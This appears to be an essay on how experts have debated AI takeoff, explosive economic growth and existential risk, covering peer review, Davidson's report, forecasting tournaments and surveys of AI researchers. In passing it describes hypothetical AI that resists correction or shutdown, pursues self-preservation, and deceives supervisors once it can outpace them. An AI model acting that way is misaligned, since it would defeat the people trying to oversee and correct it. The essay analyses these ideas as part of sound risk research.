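The journal asked for commentaries and gave two issues to them in 2012. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) thanked the contributors for their 26 pieces and remarked that some had engaged with his article in detail while others had developed their own ideas. The contributors included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, began from Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion that talked, and asked how much more inscrutable an AI+ would be. That is a good question, but answering it doesn't require deciding whether an AI+ would lead to anything greater.

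Unlike Yudkowsky, Chalmers had a group of academics who had agreed to respond in print, though some of them, including Hanson and Bostrom, already knew the argument. The choice of journal also affected what the replies could achieve. A large part of Chalmers's article is about whether a person could survive being copied into a computer, which readers of a journal on consciousness are well qualified to discuss. But the proportionality thesis is a claim about the returns to research, and the economists who measure those returns seldom read such a journal.

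The philosopher David Thorstad attacked that thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024. He argues that people who forecast such extraordinary growth need strong evidence that it can continue, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. To show that good ideas tend to get harder to find, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physics limits how far hardware can improve, and that in fields such as chess exponentially more computing power has brought only roughly linear gains.

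The figure for chips is weaker evidence against a takeoff than it looks. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose 18-fold over that period, each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers were programs, and chips of twice the density could run twice as many of them, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the need for them. Real chip research also needs factories and slow experiments, which extra programs cannot replace, so Thorstad's point about slow steps is stronger. The chess example has a problem that Chalmers had warned about, because chess strength is measured in rating points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

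Despite these weaknesses, Thorstad's paper is far more useful to an onlooker than the AAAI panel's scepticism, because anyone can see which step he rejects and check his reasons. Under Longino's norm of uptake, defenders of the hypothesis should now answer him. But his reply came 14 years after the original paper, so an onlooker who had taken the lack of a published refutation as a sign of agreement would have been wrong.

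### Cowen asks for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*. In an April 2023 post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he discussed a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person but could not understand why Hendrycks found his own verbal arguments so convincing. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted to see one for this argument before anyone leapt to extreme conclusions.

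The next month Cowen made a broader demand on the podcast *EconTalk*, which the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes at length. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and concluded that nobody had produced one in about twenty years of serious discussion. With Covid and climate change, he said, people could look at models, decide whether they liked them, and test them against data. He didn't want to dismiss any idea, but he invited worried people to "join the discourse of science" and stop writing very long pieces online that raised anxiety. According to the episode description that Cowen (2023) reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought they were too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk.

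Several people replied that models existed. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when computing power would become cheap enough to train a transformative AI, and Tom Davidson had simulated how quickly AI would take over economic tasks, including research. Neither model comes close to describing how the world would end, which was what Cowen had asked. Had he been asking about takeoff, he would have been wrong that there were no models.

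Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had come closer in a report on AI systems that seek power. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In an early version, his figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A commenter under the forum post mentioned the report but doubted that Cowen would like it, because it was not very complicated and required every step to occur. Its structure makes the assumptions easy to see and change. For example, raising the third figure, for how hard it is to build safe systems, from 40% to 80% doubles the answer. But all six numbers are Carlsmith's judgements, and nobody could have tested the result against data.

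It was also unclear what would satisfy Cowen. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human goals, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to supervise them. The commenter thought the simulation was too simple to be strong evidence, and said Cowen agreed. So Cowen wanted evidence as well as equations, and it is hard to see how anyone could provide evidence of a catastrophe that has never happened. The danger of nuclear war seems real even though physicists can calculate only what a nuclear weapon does, and nobody has an equation for whether a government will decide to build one. A third commenter thought mathematics would only lend false precision to a subject with so few known facts.

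By October, economists had nevertheless written the kind of model Cowen had asked for in April. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) posted its abstract that month, and Ely and Szentes (2024) set out the model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms that want only profit use AI to automate parts of production, including the production of more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace those that serve the economy efficiently. Ely and Szentes ask whether market competition prevents this, and find that much depends on how transparent the AI systems are. This supports Cowen's case for formal work, because it identifies a condition that people can investigate. The model does not give a probability of doom, so Hendrycks could not have used it to defend his 80%.

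Some of Cowen's critics also thought he was treating a lack of knowledge as reassurance. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander answered an earlier post in which Cowen had called existential risk from AI one distant possibility among many. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would have data on such visits, but it would be absurd to conclude that the ship was harmless. Past frequencies would not help much, because they depend on what AI is compared to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count about a dozen human-like species have each wiped out a less intelligent predecessor. He put the probability of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen would not give a number.

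Alexander was right that a missing model is not evidence of safety. But Cowen's request for a model didn't depend on assuming that it was, and pointing out the mistake added no support for Alexander's 33% figure. Asking for a model also doesn't imply that AI will stay weak. Cowen later signed a 2026 statement which, according to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, allows that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

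Cowen continued to recommend journals. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he praised a blogger's long critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario for a very fast takeoff that came with a quantitative model. The blogger found, for instance, that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve that was bound to reach infinity within a couple of years. Cowen thought the critique showed why they should have submitted their work for review. A good referee might well have caught the problem before publication, but the blogger caught it in public within about two months, and it is far from certain that a journal would have sent the scenario to a referee.

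### What happened to Growiec and Prettner

Jakub Growiec had done nearly everything Cowen asked. He is a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has spent his career on the theory of economic growth, and advises Poland's central bank. With Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, he wrote a formal paper on the risk that AI could end humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide that risk into four uncertain events. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions from humans with probability p₂, and its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not "corrigible", meaning that it will not correct those goals when they turn out to be mistaken. The probability of doom is

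p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, this comes to about 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth, without claiming to know the probabilities. The answer depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction after a takeover is as follows:

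| θ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

Growiec reported in 2025 that conference audiences had received the paper well, but that seven journals had rejected it without sending it to reviewers. *Futures*, which describes itself as a journal for the interdisciplinary study of futures, told him that the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal sent the paper to two referees, one of whom wrote four short sentences, and then rejected it.

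Both referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no factual support. Growiec replied that they had to be subjective, since there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI, and that his argument did not rely on any particular values for them. This is mostly a good answer, because the paper works out how much risk would be too much. But whether the world is over that limit depends on the actual risk. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the risk of doom below 0.01%, and anyone who puts p₃ that low could accept the table's figure of 0.28% and still want to build the technology.

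One referee found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract and said that they lacked "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways". This was unfair, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very powerful AI has good goals. Economists can still estimate what a solution would be worth, just as they can study the economics of a vaccine before anyone has made it.

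The referees also objected to the assumption that humans could never reverse an AI takeover. This was their best point, though Growiec responded with a joke about film heroes who save the world. If people regained control in half of the cases that would otherwise end in extinction, the planner in the example could accept a p₃ of about 0.56% instead of 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion would still hold at that recovery rate, but not at one close to 100%. In their revised paper they still assume that a takeover is permanent, arguing that AI capabilities grow much faster than human ones and that an AI in charge would not let anyone switch it off.

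Growiec doesn't mention any referee raising what seems a more serious problem. When θ is 1.5, the formula for well-being has a ceiling. If extinction counts as zero, people at today's level of consumption are already about 99.5% of the way to that ceiling. Even unlimited wealth could add only the last 0.5%, so the planner will risk hardly anything to get it. The low tolerance for risk is largely built into the formula, and a reader who doubts the formula has good reason to doubt the 0.28%.

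The only account of these rejections is Growiec's own, and he gives a reason for just one of the seven desk rejections. If journals desk-reject half of the papers they receive, and each decides independently, an average paper would have less than a 1% chance of seven desk rejections in a row. If they desk-reject three-quarters, the chance is about 13%. So the seven desk rejections suggest a common cause, which may have been the topic, the lack of data or something in the paper itself.

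Growiec suspected that editors found the idea of extinction frightening. He also argued that journals' preference for data does harm in this field, because AI changes so fast that results are out of date by the time they are published. He warned that if journals would not publish such scenarios, the public and policymakers would assume that economists as a whole thought transformative AI would never arrive. It is therefore risky to infer experts' views from their silence, since some may have written down what they think and had it rejected by an editor.

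### The papers that did appear

Charles Jones of Stanford, a leading growth theorist, did get a paper on the same choice between growth and survival published. "The AI Dilemma" appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In one of its examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction every year. If θ is 1, society should use the AI for about 40 years and then stop, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If θ is higher, so that extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after a few years. Jones treats extinction as a single kind of event, whereas Growiec and Prettner allow the danger to appear long after an apparently successful takeover.

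The two papers are similar enough to show that the subject alone did not make a paper unpublishable. Jones's reputation probably helped, as Growiec also thought. In 2025 Jones cited *The Economics of p(doom)* in a chapter for *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of American research economists. The NBER invited the contributions, so the volume is evidence that prominent economists wanted to discuss the subject, but weaker evidence that unsolicited papers on it could get past an editor.

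Growiec now lists his paper with Prettner as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, and the two thank the journal's editor and two anonymous reviewers for their suggestions. The published abstract is slightly milder than the 2025 version, describing current efforts on AI safety as "insufficient" rather than "vastly insufficient". The probabilities are still subjective, and Growiec and Prettner now warn readers not to attribute their illustrative values to the experts whose estimates those values match.

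The outcome weakens Growiec's complaint without refuting it. A different journal had already published his *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) before these rejections began, and another researcher told him that about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many refusals. Journals were evidently slow and reluctant to publish work on the subject, but they did publish some. An established professor can keep submitting a paper for a year or more, but someone without an academic post would have much less reason to persist and might never learn what the first seven editors had disliked.

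### The same paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how much an author's reputation contributes to a paper's success by sending reviewers a single finance paper under different names. This effect is usually impossible to isolate, because famous authors may write better papers. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so differences between institutions could not explain the reviewers' reactions.

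The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua, and the rest named nobody. Among those who replied, 38.5% accepted when they saw Smith's name, 28.5% when they saw Inoua's and 30.7% when they saw no name. Smith's famous name therefore attracted reviewers. The difference between Inoua's name and no name was small enough to be chance, so there was no clear sign that an unknown name deterred them.

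Reviewers who agreed to review the paper because of an author's name might also judge it differently, so for the main comparison Huber and his colleagues used only the 313 reports from people whose invitation had named no author. These reviewers saw a name, if at all, only when they opened the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
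|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions when they believed Smith had written the paper.

If two independent reviewers can each block a paper by recommending rejection, this paper would pass about 60% of the time under Smith's name and 12% of the time under Inoua's. Rejection is therefore much weaker evidence that a paper is bad when its author is unknown than when its author is a laureate, and acceptance is stronger evidence that it is good, because the unknown author had to overcome a handicap. Reviewers may have had a sensible reason for trusting Smith, whose earlier work was good. But a reader who is impressed by an author's fame, and again by the paper's acceptance, has partly counted the fame twice. This applies to Chalmers and Jones,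 though nobody knows how their papers would have fared without their names.

The experiment used one paper, one journal and one laureate, and the reviewers knew they were in some kind of study. Other research has found smaller effects of status. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts from more and less prestigious countries and universities, and found little difference. But an author's country and university probably matter less to a reviewer than a Nobel prize. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at those where reviewers could see authors' names.

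Huber and his colleagues recommend hiding authors' names from reviewers. That might help an outsider whose paper reaches review, but it would have done little for Growiec and Prettner, because most of their rejections came from editors. An editor who does not want a paper about human extinction can recognize one from its title.

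## Paying experts to read and to argue: reviews, tournaments and interviews

Four years before those rejections, Growiec was one of eight reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published with a long report on explosive growth. These reviewers had read the argument, so nobody could explain away their doubts as Yudkowsky had explained away the AAAI panel's. Other organisers have since rewarded sceptics for spending weeks on the other side's case.

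### Davidson's report

Open Philanthropy researcher Tom Davidson asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) whether explosive growth might happen before 2100. His shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) explains that at 30% growth a year, the economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30.

He starts with a loop that he thinks drove growth for most of history. New ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Annual growth rose from about 0.03% to 0.3% over some six thousand years, and then to 3% within a few centuries. The loop broke around 1880, because people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI could restore it if machines can replace human labour, because society could then spend its output on more AI systems, which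 would produce more ideas and more output to spend on still more AI.

An obvious objection is that ideas get harder to find. Economists often write the speed at which technology, A, improves as

dA/dt = A^φ × X

where X is research effort. If φ is negative, every advance makes the next one harder. Bloom and his colleagues, whose work on computer chips Thorstad cited, estimated φ at −2.1 for the US economy. Technology then grows, in the long run, at the growth rate of research effort divided by 3.1. For technology to improve by 30% a year, research effort would have to grow by 93% a year, which is impossible with human researchers.

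Davidson answers that machines can multiply much faster than people. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines in dollars and A is the yearly output per dollar of machines. If society invests a share s of its output in more machines, the stock grows at the rate s × A, ignoring wear and tear. For example, if society invests a fifth of its output and each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents a year, the stock grows by 10% a year. If better technology raises the 50 cents to $1.50, the stock grows by 30% a year. If new ideas become harder to find, this faster growth arrives later, but it still arrives. The argument depends on machines doing all the work, and most of his reviewers' doubts relate to that assumption.

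Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10% in the main text, and at about 30% in an appendix. He knew economists would find this high. In the best survey he could find, every expert was 90% sure that average growth in income per head to 2100 would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century data and didn't mention AI, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Davidson wanted to know what such experts would think of his arguments.

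### What the economists accepted and rejected

Benjamin Jones, who studies innovation at Northwestern University, praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusted the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. If ancient growth was 0.03%, or zero, the same reasoning would predict a hundredfold or an infinite rise. In absolute terms, growth has risen by only about three percentage points. He also calculated that 30% annual growth would make people about a thousand times richer in 25 years (the exact figure is nearer 700), whereas Americans today have only about 100 times the income a person needs to survive.

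His main objection was that bottlenecks hold back total growth. A farmer in Illinois once harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but farm products have become so cheap that farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of per cent. People spend a growing share of their money on whatever the economy is still bad at producing, and those things are the bottlenecks. An AI with a brilliant theory of physics might still have to wait years for a larger particle collider to test it.

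Davidson and Jones then disagreed about a number. Suppose AI makes half of all economic tasks infinitely productive while the other half stay as they are. Output is then multiplied by

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for the other. Jones thought output would rise by only 50%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Davidson took two-thirds as the standard value, which makes output four times as large. Even that is only about five years of growth at 30%, so AI would have to keep taking over the remaining tasks for the boom to last.

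Davidson conceded that the tenfold argument depends on unreliable data about ancient times, and that 30% growth is less plausible the longer it is supposed to continue. Jones conceded that a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, was easier to believe. He had declined from the start to give a probability, so there is no way to tell how much his view changed.

Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, agreed that nobody should dismiss explosive growth just because it has never happened, but he was wary of extrapolating from history. His daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. He thought the best argument for explosive growth was that AI researchers could multiply faster than human ones. If AI could replace people in all tasks, he gave about a 20% chance to explosive growth in productivity,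 but roughly zero to explosive growth in output. If real wages rose by 10% a year, a worker who started at 21 would be four times better off by 35 and might retire. People would also spend their money on things that are valuable because they are inefficient to make, like handmade suits.

In the emails that followed, Davidson pointed out that people might never have enough health, and that rival countries might never have enough weapons. Vollrath agreed with both points and allowed that productivity might not level off until it was 100 or 1,000 times today's. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 18 years, so his concession is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero unless people would take nearly all of the gain as leisure.

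Paul Gaggl, another economist, spent about seven hours on the report and thought its assessment quite reasonable. He calculated that 30% annual growth would raise the world's average annual income from about $23,000 to $4 billion in 46 years. He chose $4 billion as a rough limit on what one person could consume, and wondered what would drive growth after that.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek took faster-than-exponential growth seriously but warned against projecting it from past data. He argued that extrapolating the trend in animal size up to the dinosaurs would have predicted creatures tall enough to touch the moon. He also separated growth from takeoff more sharply than Davidson had. He imagined humans and AIs on two islands that trade with each other. The AIs' economy doubles every year, but humans buy only a few of its services and pay more and more for energy, so human output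 barely rises. He considered this one of the most likely outcomes, so an economist could expect an AI takeoff and still predict ordinary growth statistics.

None of these four economists found a mistake in the claim that growth would explode if machines did everything and people wanted the results, but they doubted those two conditions. Karnofsky had concluded that AI researchers had no hidden counterarguments to the case for AI risk, but economists did have counterarguments to explosive growth. Davidson had already found most of these in print, including in a paper co-written by Benjamin Jones, but he had missed Vollrath's point about leisure. The reviewers are not a random sample of economists, because Open Philanthropy chose them and published only the reviews whose writers gave permission.

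### Clancy against Besiroglu

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated the same forecast over several rounds in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Clancy, an economist who writes about research on innovation, was a prominent sceptic of Davidson's report and worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded it. Besiroglu, whose paper with Erdil put explosive growth at about even odds, worked at MIT and at the research group Epoch. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

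Clancy used a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing something requires completing every one of a great many tasks. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the others. But ideas get harder to find, so each task also needs 1% more hours each year. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. If machines suddenly took over half the tasks and did them instantly, progress would only double in speed. A tenfold speed-up would require them to take over 90%, and even that would fade unless they took over the rest fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

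Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably needs accelerating or complete automation, and said AI would bring that automation. He argued that engineers used to automate one small job at a time, but a model trained with more computing power gets better at many tasks at once, and computing power can be expanded much faster with money than the supply of engineers can. He estimated that with 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many "digital workers" would have the same effect as doubling every human input. To argue that growth will stay ordinary, Clancy would have to show that AI could never do some large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter.

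Clancy replied with a long list of obstacles. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Lawyers and plumbers need licences. People pay to see live musicians although they can listen to better performances at home, and AI systems working for rival advertisers would mostly cancel each other out. He didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but expected them to add up. Besiroglu had answers to several, arguing for example that a company with enough money could launch dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy found these answers speculative. By this stage the disagreement had moved from economic theory to how many obstacles there were, and both were guessing without data.

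Near the end, Clancy said he distrusted the whole exercise because he doubted that reasoning from models could reveal much about a world so far outside experience. If it could, intelligence would be very powerful, and machines with much more of it might well transform the economy. So his doubts about the forecast and about AI supported each other. His position is consistent, but he is hard to persuade because a low opinion of such arguments is part of it.

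Besiroglu concluded that any estimate from 25% to 75% was sensible, a range that still excluded Clancy's estimate. Clancy suggested that they meet again when income per head had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

### A tournament designed to produce agreement

When two people keep disagreeing in a magazine, they may just be stubborn. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the organisers rewarded people for explaining their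 reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say, on the theory that this required understanding its best arguments. But participants could also predict the other group's answers fairly well by remembering its numbers.

Most of the tournament was about catastrophes, but participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate began at 5% and the AI experts' at 25%. After months of argument, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%, widening the gap from a factor of five to a factor of ten. Whether the superforecasters deserve more trust depends partly on how accurate the tournament's short-term forecasts were.

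The organisers had asked for dozens of forecasts, so perhaps nobody had spent long enough on AI. In 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The project required far more of them than Yudkowsky had ever asked of a critic. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying the other side's arguments, and had to summarise them to the other side's satisfaction.

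| Group | Forecast | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 25% | 25% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned, 2023 | The same | 25% | 20% |

The second study was about human extinction or a collapse nearly as bad, so it is only indirect evidence about takeoff. Someone can expect a very fast takeoff that goes well or a slow one that ends in disaster.

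It did rule out some explanations of the gap. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the best they found was independent testers discovering AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap, so disagreement about the next few years explained very little. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. For a wider range of harms over that period, including very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. A good part of their dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon AI could do such damage, which bears on the speed of AI progress.

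### Do starting beliefs explain the gap?

Clancy, the sceptic from the 2023 debate, reports in the Asterisk essay that he and his opponents are still having it with the same arguments. Economists mostly expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth, while technologists expect much more, sometimes as much as 30. He thinks the disagreement persists because the arguments on both sides are weak. Weak evidence should leave people close to their prior probabilities, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

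Clancy admits that this is partly circular, since he could call any argument weak if it failed to persuade. So he examines the arguments themselves, starting with a 2026 growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Under some assumptions, growth in the model passes 20% and rises toward infinity, while under others it continues as usual. Readers still have to choose the assumptions, and will probably choose the ones that already seemed natural to them.

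This describes the 2023 debate well, but it fits the tournament less well. Suppose two people agree that an argument doubles the odds of explosive growth. Someone at 5% should then go to about 9.5%, and someone at 25% should go to 40%. The second person's odds are still 6.3 times the first's. People with different priors who agree about the strength of a strong argument can therefore stay just as far apart after hearing it, which is why Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. So the failure to converge does not by itself show that the arguments were weak.

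If the two groups had differed only in their starting estimates, they would also have changed their odds by the same factor. The superforecasters' odds roughly halved. The same change would have taken the experts from 25% to about 14%, but their median did not move. Perhaps the experts had already heard the arguments, while the superforecasters, hearing the full case for the first time, had expected a stronger one and lowered their estimates. Or the groups may have disagreed about what the arguments showed. The medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they can also shift because some participants drop out.

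Other writers give more specific diagnoses. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ mainly over "weak links", the bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones and Clancy stressed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread of forecasts to three assumptions that people can already test. These accounts are compatible with Clancy's, because expectations about bottlenecks are a kind of starting belief. But they offer more hope of resolving the disagreement, because forecasters who disagree about bottlenecks should make different predictions about the next few years, and evidence from those years can be much stronger than anything in a debate.

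If Clancy is right, an economist's considered rejection of explosive growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the argument was not strong enough to overcome what the economist already believed about growth. Whether that belief deserves deference depends on how relevant a century of steady growth is to an economy that can manufacture its own workers, which is what the two camps disagree about.

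### AI researchers and the case for AI risk

AI researchers have had fewer chances to respond to the argument at length, and the main studies of their responses are about catastrophe. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed nearly 100 of them and put the standard arguments for existential risk from AI to each one, so all of them had heard the case. When Gates contacted them again some months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly one in seven had done something new in their work because of it. Answers like these overstate the effect a little because people are polite to an interviewer they have met, and a lasting effect need not mean agreement. Still, the response was much larger than in the adversarial collaboration, probably because many of the researchers were hearing the arguments for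 the first time.

Gates and Collin Burns then tested which readings such researchers found persuasive by asking 28 of them to rate several introductions to AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that machine-learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical texts that other machine-learning researchers had written for them. This supports Hanson's advice to Yudkowsky to write for the people he wanted to convince. But the technical texts also tended to be by authors the readers respected, so the test can't establish whether the content or the name made the difference. Huber and his colleagues could separate the two only because they put different names on the same paper.

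Severin Field, who later interviewed AI researchers about intelligence explosions, asked how much they knew about the case for concern. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. One of the ideas he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is a basic part of most arguments that AI could be dangerous, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which cannot be right if the 63% is.)

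The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents thought of future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, much as Karnofsky had in 2012, and considered the risks overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group knew less about AI safety, and Field found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its concepts. He suggested that communication should start with teaching those concepts. Growiec and Prettner went further and cited him as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to these ideas differs.

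Field's correlation doesn't establish that. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, as Hanson complained in 2010. The sample also included AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, who are both well informed about AI's dangers and worried by them. In a hypothetical sample of 100, ten are safety researchers who all know the concept and are all worried. Of the other 90, a third know the concept, and 40% are worried whether they know it or not. Then 55% of those who know the concept are worried, compared with 40% of the rest, even though learning it changed nobody's mind.

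The same poor reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could claim that people worry because they don't understand how AI works. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed also didn't reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Field also ran an experiment that could separate cause from selection. He gave each respondent one of four texts at random and asked about their beliefs before and after. One text was by Stuart Russell, and another came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been one of Davidson's eight reviewers. The comparison text was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. But with 111 respondents, fewer than 30 read each text, so the experiment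 could detect only a large effect, and a short passage can convey only a little of any argument. The adversarial collaboration exposed people to the arguments much more thoroughly, though they were mostly superforecasters rather than AI researchers. Its sceptics learned the case for concern well enough to restate it to the satisfaction of people who believed it, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

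## Judging forecasters by their record: the 2008 debate, AI 2027 and the experts

A layperson who cannot follow an argument can still check whether the person making it has been right before. Goldman thought this was perhaps the best evidence of expertise a novice could get, and a novice can collect it without any expert reading or endorsing anything. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote several hundred pages that can be checked this way. Experts and superforecasters have also made predictions, and the dates for some of them have now passed.

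### Grading the 2008 debate

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn graded the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Working from one large document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst moments. 1a3orn kept only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in, and scored each in favor of the man whose followers would have been less surprised by events. All of them were side predictions the two men made while arguing about takeoff, rather than predictions about takeoff itself.

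Yudkowsky won the disagreement about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing, and suggested replacing all its English words with random strings to see what it could still do. Today's leading systems don't use it. Yudkowsky also did slightly better on whether AI would arrive before emulated brains, although both men had said they were very unsure.

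Hanson's view of how much AI systems could share with each other has held up better than Yudkowsky's. AI designs varied widely in 2008, and Yudkowsky concluded that one AI could hardly use what another had learned, or benefit much from another's improvements. This was one of his reasons for expecting a single AI to pull ahead. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then converge on a standard one. AI designs have since converged on neural networks, and mostly on the transformer. Engineers now routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and can merge two related image generators by averaging their internal numbers.

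Yudkowsky's most important mistake was expecting better algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He guessed that a program as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power researchers used for training doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on it.

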